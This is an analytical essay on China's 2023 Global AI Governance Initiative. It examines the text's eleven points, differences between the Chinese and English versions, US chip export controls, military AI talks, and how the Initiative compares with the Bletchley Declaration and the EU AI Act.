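# China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023: its text and principles

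## How the Initiative came about and what kind of document it is

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is the Chinese government's statement of principles on how countries should develop, trade and regulate artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has about 900 words in three opening paragraphs, a one-line transition and eleven points. The original does not number the points, so the numbers in the table follow the order of the text.

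| Point | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | People-centred development of AI; AI for sustainable development and climate |
| 2 | Respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products; no manipulation or interference |
| 3 | AI for good; international law; terrorist misuse; prudence in military use |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; open source; opposition to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures |
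| 5 | Testing by risk level; tiered and category-based management; human control |
| 6 | Privacy and data security |
| 7 | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| 8 | Ethical rules, review and accountability |
| 9 | Wide participation and consensus, with respect for national differences |
| 10 | Technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against AI risks |
| 11 | A stronger voice and assistance for developing countries; talks on a UN-based AI institution |

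"Exclusive groups" are coalitions that, in Beijing's view, keep other countries from developing AI. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the term Chinese and UN diplomats use for sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without UN authority. The obvious example in 2023 was the US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

### Where the wording came from

Much of the Initiative's wording comes from a paper on AI ethics that China had submitted eleven months earlier. Xinhua (2022) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted it on 16 November 2022 to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) pairs a people-centred approach with "AI for good", the ideas that open points 1 and 3 of the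 Initiative. Point 8 closely follows the paper's sequence: ethics first, then norms and accountability mechanisms, then clear "responsibilities and power boundaries", then the rights of various groups, then a timely answer to ethical concerns at home and abroad. Agile governance, tiered and category-based management (sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and treating each class differently), human control and traceability also come from the 2022 paper. Point 4 repeats the paper's complaint about "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction", but only the Chinese text of the Initiative keeps the word "malicious" (恶意).

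The larger change is in who has to act. The Chinese government's 2022 paper addressed nearly every demand to governments, which were to require developers to keep AI under human control, prohibit unlawful uses, set up emergency and compensation mechanisms, and guarantee the public's right to know. The Initiative omits compensation, emergency mechanisms and the right to know, and addresses its remaining demands to an unspecified "we" or directly to "R&D entities". The 2022 paper is therefore more exacting about what a state should do at home.

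Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, supplied more of the political material in a speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023. Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, warned of misuse by terrorists, backed a central role for the UN and asked for a stronger voice for developing countries, all of which reappear in points 3 and 11 of the Initiative. Zhang also accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony, a complaint the Initiative repeats without mentioning a country. The Initiative also omits two of Zhang's most concrete safety demands: that humans keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", and that autonomous killing by machines must not occur. It has only more general phrases about human control and a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

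Set against those two statements, the new material is fairly limited:

- In point 2, suppliers of AI must obey the laws of the countries they supply, and China opposes the use of AI to interfere in other states.
- In point 4, Zhang's plea for equal access for developing countries has become an equal right for all countries, which includes China. The call for open-source release is new there, and so is the attack on technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and disruption of the AI supply chain.
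- Point 5 has a testing system based on risk levels, where Zhang had spoken only of evaluation across the life cycle of AI.
- Point 10 has no counterpart in either statement.
- Point 11 refers to an international institution. Eight months earlier, in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), the Chinese government had offered to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation".

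Most of the additions, then, concern relations between states. The regulatory content was largely ready to hand.

### Chip controls, BRICS and Bletchley

The background to point 4 is a set of US export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau argued in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The Chinese position paper with its line on "malicious obstruction" followed forty days later.

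On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech, the bureau tightened the rules. Its release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), describes a new "performance density" threshold to stop chipmakers from designing around the old limit, and a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, to its trade blacklist. The Initiative was probably not a reply to this package, since one day leaves hardly any time to draft one and Chinese diplomats had been voicing the grievance since 2022.

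Xi had also been building a forum for AI outside the West. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2023), his speech of 23 August 2023 at the Johannesburg summit of the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), says that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date". Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, describes the study group as a "Global South" alternative to Western efforts, which mostly centre on rich countries that produce AI. Huang also calls the Initiative's timing striking, since it came just before a British summit on AI safety and a new round of the Hiroshima process, the talks on AI among the G7 group of rich democracies, to which China does not belong. Beijing may well have timed the Initiative to get its principles out first, but the Forum's date also had a separate reason,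 the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road programme.

The British summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two weeks after Xi's speech. CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative there, and that Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, kept close to its text in his remarks. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that Wu repeated the people-centred wording of point 1, and Reuters reports that he repeated the sentence from point 4 on equal rights to develop and use AI.

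China then signed the summit's joint statement. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed to it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) overlaps with the Initiative on fairness, explainability, privacy and help for developing countries. Unlike the Initiative, it focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on the "serious, even catastrophic, harm" they might cause, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not address export controls or exclusive groups, and it refers several times to human rights, a term the Initiative does not use. Any rivalry the dates suggest did not stop China from taking part in the British process and signing its statement.

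### From the speech to the United Nations

In the Forum speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), Xi announced eight steps to support the Belt and Road. Xi spent two sentences on the Initiative, under the fifth step, on science and technology. Xi said that China "will put forward" the Initiative at the Forum and was ready for more exchanges and dialogue. The speech contains none of the Initiative's eleven points.

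The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the full text in Chinese and English in a release titled *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the publication to 18 October, the day of the speech.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), delivered the same day, explained the text. The remarks grouped China's proposals under development, security and governance, headings that do not appear in the Initiative, and called them a "constructive approach" to universal concerns. They also linked the Initiative to Xi's broader Global Development Initiative, Global Security Initiative and Global Civilization Initiative. The summary is milder than the document. It includes the Initiative's opposition to ideological lines and exclusive groups but omits its opposition to monopolies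 and unilateral coercive measures. It also does not mention sovereignty, military AI, privacy or discrimination.

The ministry posted the English text on its site on 20 October. Three days later Zhang wrote to the UN Secretary-General. On 30 October the UN distributed the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), with the Initiative as an annex, as General Assembly document A/78/565. Zhang had asked for the letter to be circulated under five agenda items, none specifically about AI: technology for development, science and innovation, information security, cybercrime, and the treaty banning biological weapons.

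### The opening paragraphs

The Initiative's first paragraph describes AI as a source of huge opportunities and unpredictable risks, and its governance as a common task for all countries. The second paragraph is harder for an outsider to understand because it consists largely of set phrases from Chinese diplomacy.

One of them is "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体). Xi introduced the idea in Moscow in 2013, and China's State Council Information Office explained it at length in *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), three weeks before the Initiative appeared. Its core claim is that the fortunes of all countries are now so closely linked that they should cooperate whatever their political systems. The Information Office also uses the phrase polemically, against "bloc politics" and against "universal values" as a handful of Western countries define them. It includes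 under the phrase a rule that countries should not draw lines by ideology or form exclusive blocs, which Point 4 of the Initiative applies to AI.

The other is "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". "Common" means that every country's security counts, and "comprehensive" means that threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks count as well as war. "Cooperative" means choosing dialogue over force, and "sustainable" reflects the belief that lasting security needs economic development. The Information Office contrasts this vision with the Cold War mentality and argues that no country can achieve stability by destabilizing others. By that standard, a state that cuts a rival off from chips to protect itself is seeking security at the rival's expense, though US officials would answer that the chips go into weapons.

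Here "security" is about relations between states. In the third paragraph, which calls for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", it is a property of the technology. The Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both security and safety. Huang noticed that the official English uses "security" where earlier statements used "safety", and suggested that China might be moving towards more pragmatic concerns. The evidence for such a shift is weak. The Chinese word had not changed, the official English of Xi's August speech in Johannesburg already used "secure", and Wu spoke of "AI safety" at Bletchley, according to the official translation that Reuters quoted.

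The third paragraph also contains the clearest difference between the two language versions. In English it begins "We call on all countries to enhance information exchange and technological cooperation", which reads as a new appeal. In the foreign ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, it begins 我们重申, "we reaffirm", so China is restating a position it already holds. A bilingual copy of Xi's August BRICS speech, *Seeking Development Through Solidarity and Cooperation and Shouldering Our Responsibility for Peace* (2023), has the same sequence almost character for character: information exchange and technological cooperation, joint prevention of risks, frameworks and standards with broad consensus, and the same four adjectives. Xi was addressing the BRICS countries, which the drafters replaced with "all countries" eight weeks later.

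The paragraph ends by welcoming companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals as well as governments, under the principles of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". This is the Belt and Road slogan (共商共建共享), which appears in the English translation of Xi's Forum speech as "planning together, building together, and benefiting together".

### Legal character

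The eleven points follow the line "To make this happen, we would like to suggest the following". The Chinese is just 我们倡议 ("we propose" or "we appeal for"), and 倡议 is also the word translated as "Initiative" in the title. The rest of the wording also suits a proposal. In the English points, China "opposes" four times, "calls for" once and "supports" once, and nearly everything else is "should". "Shall", the usual verb of treaty obligation, does not occur. "Must" occurs once, at the start of point 3, but the Chinese there has the ordinary "should" (应), so the translators added the extra force. Most of the Chinese points also lack a grammatical subject, and the "we" in the English could mean China or humanity at large, which makes it hard to hold Beijing to any particular sentence.

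A state can bind itself by a public promise if it clearly intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice found that France had shown this intention, and held it to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Initiative's wording, "would like to suggest", shows no such intention. The Initiative also has no signatories, deadlines, budget, or body to monitor or enforce it. Xi's Forum speech gave figures for other steps, including two financing windows of 350 billion yuan each, another 80 billion yuan for the Silk Road Fund, and 1,000 small aid projects, but gave none for the AI Initiative. Circulating the text at the UN did not change its status, since Zhang sent it to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and the General Assembly did not vote on it. Other governments did agree to the Bletchley Declaration, though it is not a treaty either.

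Officials nevertheless used the text. At a meeting on cybersecurity standards in early November 2023, Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, proposed treating the Initiative as a guiding framework for new standards and a key part of international cooperation. His remarks were reported by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Two years later, the Chinese government submitted the Initiative again, with its opening unchanged, in the *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN panel on science and technology. Other states had no agreement to sign until July 2026, when 29 countries joined China in founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Fortune (2026) reported.

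## What the text says about people, sovereignty and equal rights to AI

Points 1 to 4 cover whom AI should serve and what countries owe one another when they build, sell or refuse to sell it. The official English version differs from the Chinese in all four points, and in points 2 and 4 the differences change which conduct China is condemning.

### People and society

Point 1 calls for a "people-centered approach" that increases the wellbeing of humanity, on two conditions. The first is to ensure 社会安全, the safety of society, which means public order and protection from harm. The official English is "ensuring social security", which could be mistaken for pensions and unemployment benefits, but the Chinese term for that system is 社会保障. In practice, a government decides when the condition is met.

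The second condition is respect for 人类权益, "the rights and interests of humanity", rather than 人权, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights. China's constitution uses 人权, and according to Huang the Chinese government's 2022 paper on AI ethics discussed human rights and basic freedoms. 权益 is a common word in Chinese statutes for legal entitlements such as those of consumers, and the Initiative applies it to humanity as a whole. A person can assert a human right against a government, but it is hard to say who could assert the rights and interests of humanity, or against whom.

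China accepted the term "human rights" in the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, so the Initiative's wording does not mean that it refuses the term. In 2021 it had also signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang points out that this pledge would have banned China's own practices. China's signature on a rights text is therefore weak evidence of how it uses AI at home.

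Chinese commentators mostly read "people-centred" as a promise of material benefit. This fits the rest of point 1, which covers sustainable development, climate change and biodiversity. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, argues that for many developing countries, using AI in healthcare, education and farming is more urgent than debating the most advanced models. Xiao, who is vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the Initiative the "normative foundation" of China's later proposals.

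Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, objects on human rights grounds that China's proposals contain no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. Wang also cites a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that China was using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. Point 1 does not clearly rule out such surveillance, and a government could defend it as protecting 社会安全. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of point 1. Wang's complaint that China did not sign the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is weaker, since China took no part in negotiating it.

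### Whose law applies

Point 2 covers anyone who supplies AI products and services to another country. In the English text, suppliers should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Chinese text adds a duty that the English omits, 接受他国法律管辖, which Wang translates as "accepting their legal jurisdiction". Without this clause, a supplier could obey a country's laws but still refuse to answer to its regulators or courts. The translators may have thought it redundant.

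Under this rule, a Chinese chatbot company in Europe would have to answer to European regulators, and an American one in China would have to follow China's 2023 rules on generative AI. According to Wang, those rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Point 2 does not distinguish laws that protect users from laws that censor them. Wang objects that such clauses put state authority ahead of international human rights standards. In *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a collection of Chinese commentaries, Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes AI policy as essentially a matter of national sovereignty, but also wants countries to agree on a unified standard.

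The second sentence of point 2 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries. The Chinese version opposes using an advantage in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes. In October 2023, the United States had that advantage. Huang compares the sentence with the fears of losing control that Chinese policymakers expressed after the release of ChatGPT. The English version omits "advantage" and so applies to everyone. As Chinese models spread abroad, the Chinese version increasingly applies to China as well.

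OpenAI has reported some evidence of conduct that point 2 condemns. In June 2025 it said it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts and comments in bulk, some of them about Taiwan. Their probable origin in China does not prove that the government ordered the work.

Wang cites three European assessments which found that leading Chinese models distort information on subjects well beyond Chinese politics, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The China Media Project, a research group, found that a Ugandan chatbot adapted from Alibaba's Qwen-3 model repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Another of the group's studies found that some companies using a DeepSeek model abroad tried to remove the bias, sometimes without success, and that others did not try.

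Whether this counts as manipulation under point 2 depends on intent. Chinese developers have to build these controls in for the home market, and the controls may simply remain when the model is used abroad, but the effect on a reader in Kampala is much the same whether or not the developers intended it.

### AI for good, and military AI

Point 3 begins with "AI for good" (智能向善) and ties it to six "common values": peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. It defines none of them. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, gave Beijing's current reading in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026). Sun said that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI, and that AI should not reflect the culture of only one country or the civilization of one region. On that reading, the list mainly protects differences between countries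 and gives a citizen little help in a dispute with a government over what "democracy" or "freedom" requires.

In the English version, the point also includes a call for countries to "respect the relevant international laws". The Chinese wording is firmer, 遵守适用的国际法 ("comply with applicable international law"). Neither version identifies the law that applies.

The Initiative then calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups, all of which are non-state actors. Only the last sentence covers misuse by armies, and it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It does not prohibit any weapon or require a human to approve an attack. Point 5 requires human control, but it addresses this requirement to "R&D entities" and does not mention armed forces.

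China's record on more specific military texts is mixed. In February 2023 it endorsed a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague. Wang reports that it refused to endorse the blueprint from the Seoul summit in September 2024, and that neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the Spanish summit in early 2026. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

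Talks with Washington went further in 2026. CBS News reported a September agreement in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI. As he described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This is much more definite than "prudent and responsible", but it rests on one official's description of a conversation.

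The same week, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which China had submitted its 2022 paper, met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Russia led the objections. The meeting ended with a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, so China has not yet had to show which restrictions it would accept.

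### Equal rights to AI

Point 4 is the longest of the four and the one Beijing cites most often. Its central claim is that every country, whatever its size, strength or "social system", should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The Chinese text is more assertive, stating that all countries already *have* (都有) this right. Other governments have since agreed to documents that use the phrase. Wang finds almost the same words in the September 2025 declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia and India.

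The equal right to AI in Point 4 belongs to countries. The point does not mention a researcher's right to use a foreign model, or a citizen's right to refuse an AI system the state has chosen. The phrase "social system" means that a one-party state has the same claim to AI as a democracy and that suppliers should not make access depend on political reform.

The next sentence concerns open source. In English, "we call for" countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms. The Chinese verb is 鼓励, "encourage", which is weaker. China then opposes two kinds of conduct:

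- drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development;
- using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain.

The Chinese text puts 恶意 ("maliciously") before both "obstruct" and "disrupt". The English version omits the word, so it condemns obstruction whatever the motive. A government that restricts exports for a sincere security reason could say that the Chinese text does not apply to it.

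### A chip ban under point 4

Suppose the United States forbids the sale of an advanced chip to a Chinese AI company. In November 2026, such a chip would be one more advanced than Nvidia's H200, which Bessent said was the best China could buy under licence.

The equal right to develop AI does not obviously include a right to buy parts from a particular seller, and point 4 does not oblige anyone to sell. The clause on exclusive groups does not fit a ban by one country very well. It fits better when allies join in, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023 with controls on chipmaking equipment.

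The last clause fits the US ban best. The ban is unilateral, since no UN body authorised it, and it creates a barrier and removes a link from the supply chain. It is less clearly "coercive", because coercion usually means pressure to change a policy, and Washington presents the ban as a way to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. Under the Chinese text, there is also the question of whether the ban is malicious.

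In 2022, the US government justified its chip controls on security grounds, arguing that the chips would help China build weapons and commit human rights abuses. It repeated this argument on 16 November 2026, when it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop buyers from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries, and that sensitive technologies must not threaten US national security. Bessent added that Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence.

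Beijing replied the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who accused Washington of overstretching national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

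American politicians have given Beijing some support for its view of the motive. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the new rule as a help to national security and a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". Bessent regards the lead itself as a security measure. If that is right, slowing China down and protecting the United States are the same policy, and a test based on malice cannot distinguish between them. Point 4 also lacks the exception for essential security interests found in world trade law, and no body exists to decide whether a particular restriction is malicious.

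The English wording of point 4 fairly clearly opposes the ban. Whether the Chinese wording does too depends on whose account of the motive for the ban one believes. Washington has not broken a promise in either case, because it never agreed to the Initiative.

The 2026 rule gives Beijing a better argument than the original ban did, because it regulates activity in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use the controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-owned buyers. A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer may therefore need a US licence even if it obeys every Malaysian law. Guo called this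 "long-arm jurisdiction", and it is hard to reconcile with the respect for national sovereignty in point 2.

### China's own restrictions

China has also used export controls. In April 2025 it retaliated against the United States by requiring licences to export several rare-earth materials, which chipmakers and carmakers need (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The shortages threatened factory production in Europe and the United States. Both governments suspended some of their export controls under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

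These controls were unilateral, created a barrier and disrupted a supply chain on which AI hardware depends. Under the English wording, they conflict with point 4 as much as the American chip ban does. Beijing could answer that it was responding to pressure and so had no malicious intent, but only the Chinese wording allows that defence. The same defence would also let any government excuse its restrictions as a response to another's.

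The call to share AI technology has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration, which published the Initiative, had recently banned Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, and the editor of Huang's essay said this made the call awkward. Beijing can answer that under Point 2 foreign services must obey Chinese law, but the ban still cut Chinese developers off from one of the main places for such sharing.

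China's record on releasing models is much better. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), economist Alicia García Herrero names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai among the Chinese labs that release capable models with open weights. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and adapt it without the developer's permission. A fully open source release would also include the training data and code. Leading US labs mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Chinese companies also withhold some weights. Alibaba published many Qwen models but did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

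### A fair demand or a self-interested one

The best argument for point 4 is that most countries cannot make advanced chips or train leading models, so their access depends on decisions by a few governments and companies. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil therefore have reason to want a rule against being cut off, whatever China's motives for proposing it. Xiao accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns but argues that chip controls and limits on computing power are creating new digital divides. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, says that rapid changes in US policy, including brief export licensing for foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more predictable partner. Huang, who is wary of Beijing's aims, also thinks that Western countries should offer others "equitable, safe, and structured access".

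One criticism is that point 4 serves China's own interests. Huang reads it as a way to win favour among developing countries and to resist US efforts to hold back China's chip industry and its most advanced AI. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, is more worried about the sovereignty language. In the CEIAS collection, Caster argues that China's model of digital governance is in effect free of international human rights law, and that respect for "cyber sovereignty" means deference to state control of information. On this reading, point 4 gives every government a claim to the technology whatever its political system, and point 2 gives that government the final say over how people within its borders may use it.

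The demand for access is reasonable, and self-interest alone does not make it unfair. Caster's objection is harder to answer, because a state could receive everything promised in point 4 and use it against its own population without contradicting any specific commitment in the first four points. To answer the objection, the text would have to give people rights against their own governments, which point 1 does not do.

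Open release also serves China's trade interest, though this may not last. García Herrero describes open weights as a strategy to make Chinese models the global default, especially in developing countries, and to erode the market share and pricing power of American rivals. But a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download. Competition has squeezed margins across the Chinese industry, and García Herrero doubts that the companies can finance the race on those terms. Point 4 only "encourages" open release, so a Chinese lab that needs the revenue can stop publishing its weights without going against the text.

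## What the text asks of developers and regulators

Points 5 to 8 and point 10 cover how developers should build AI, how governments should test it, and what both owe the people whose data goes into it. None of the five points names a regulator or a penalty. Many of the terms come from Chinese regulation, which often makes their meaning clearer than the Initiative does.

### Testing, grading and human control

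For regulators, the first sentence of point 5 calls for "agile governance" (敏捷治理), which means revising rules as the technology changes instead of waiting for one complete law. It also calls for tiered and category-based management (分类分级管理). China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses this method for data, which officials sort by type and by the damage that a leak or tampering could do. For AI, the method would put a film recommendation tool and a system that runs a power grid under different rules.

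The main proposal in the sentence is a testing system, which the English and Chinese versions describe differently. The English describes a system "based on AI risk levels", so the risk level is assigned first and determines the test. The Chinese (风险等级测试评估体系) can also mean a system for finding out the risk level. The order matters for a new model because nobody knows how dangerous it is until it has been tested.

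The second sentence addresses "R&D entities", meaning developers, so a hospital or bank that uses another company's model has no duties under it. Developers should improve explainability (how well people can understand why a system gave a particular answer) and predictability (how well they can tell in advance what it will do). The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration, gives the reason for both. If nobody can follow a model's internal workings, it is hard to trace a fault to its source or decide who is responsible for it. Traceability is a partial remedy, since records of the data, model versions and decisions behind an output help investigators even when the model is opaque.

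Developers should also "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is the strictest wording in point 5, because "ensure" and "always" do not allow for partial progress. It is also hard to apply. An employee who approves a thousand automated decisions an hour is formally in control, as is an engineer who can switch a system off but cannot tell when to do so, and neither arrangement clearly fails the requirement.

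### Why the English has "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which English-language AI policy usually separates. Safety means preventing harm from a system's own errors or behaviour, such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose, and security means protecting the system against attackers, such as a thief trying to copy a model. "Data security" is the natural translation in point 6, but "more secure" AI in the opening paragraphs leaves out the safety meaning.

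Later translators made other choices for *anquan*, so the English wording seems to depend on the translator. TC260 used "Safety" in the English title of the Framework it wrote to implement the Initiative. In July 2025, Chinese companies and institutes published the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), whose Chinese title has only *anquan* where the English has "Security and Safety".

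The political sense of *anquan* matters more. TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content. A Chinese *anquan* test can check whether a model will help someone build a weapon and whether it will criticise the Communist Party. A foreign reader would expect a safety test to cover only weapons.

### A powerful model under point 5

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model that writes software, answers medical questions and finds weaknesses in computer networks. The company wants to release the model worldwide and follow point 5.

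The model first needs a risk level, but point 5 does not list any or specify whether to grade models by their abilities, their use or their number of users. The model might be low-risk in a homework app and high-risk in a hospital if graded by use, but its hacking skills would make it high-risk everywhere if graded by ability.

The company's own staff, a ministry, a private laboratory or a foreign institute could do the testing the Initiative calls for. The test could come before or after release, and nobody has to publish the result.

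If a test shows that a model can break into a company's network without help, point 5 calls only for a "rapid and effective response", which could mean a warning label, restricted access or withdrawal. Without a risk threshold, a developer can run every test, get alarming results and still release the model. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, argues for strict thresholds like those for other high-risk technologies.

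Chinese scholars had already drafted more specific requirements for developers and regulators. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a proposal from a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences research group, dated two months before the Initiative. China has not enacted it. The proposal would have the state keep a "negative list" of AI products that could do serious damage. Developers would need a permit even to begin research on a listed product, and the regulator could suspend or revoke the permit after major security incidents. Developers would also have to test all products, listed or not, before putting them on the market. The Initiative's drafters therefore had a detailed scheme available, but one with a national AI office and permits would have been hard to offer to every country.

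The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the same issues in binding law. It sorts uses of AI into four classes and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Class in the EU AI Act | Example | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | Ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
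| Transparency risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |
| General-purpose model | A model for many different tasks | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Additional testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

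The model in the example would probably belong in the last row. Its developer would have to test it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it found. The European AI Office could run its own evaluation. The European Commission could restrict the model or order its withdrawal, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A European developer knows which authority it has to convince, but European law does not settle how much risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties for the most powerful models into a voluntary code of practice, in which companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Some of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties also do not apply until 2027 or later.

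### Personal data, discrimination and ethics

Point 6 calls on countries to "gradually" build laws on privacy and data security, and opposes theft, tampering, leaking and "other illegal collection and use of personal information". Because the word "illegal" (非法) depends on domestic law, the point doesn't cover collection that domestic law permits, including collection by the state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, is broader because it prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and Point 6 has no equivalent of "arbitrary". A surveillance programme that national law allows can therefore still violate the Covenant.

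China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, shows the practical effect. Companies need a person's consent, or another ground listed in the law, to process their data, and people can refuse a fully automated decision that has a major effect on them. State bodies may collect only the data that their statutory duties require, but they don't need consent, and they don't have to give notice where it would interfere with those duties. A police database that meets these conditions is consistent with point 6.

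Point 7 opposes bias based on "ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders, etc." at every stage from data collection to use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI add region, age, occupation and health to that list, and the standards committee TC260 uses the longer list too. Point 7 doesn't specify how to measure fairness. A hiring model might recommend men and women at the same rate but make more mistakes about women. Whether it discriminates depends on which measure the developer picks, and point 7 gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge that choice.

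Point 8 calls for ethical principles, a review system and accountability. "Ethics first" (伦理先行) means considering ethical problems before research goes ahead. The text does not identify the reviewers or give them the power to stop a project.

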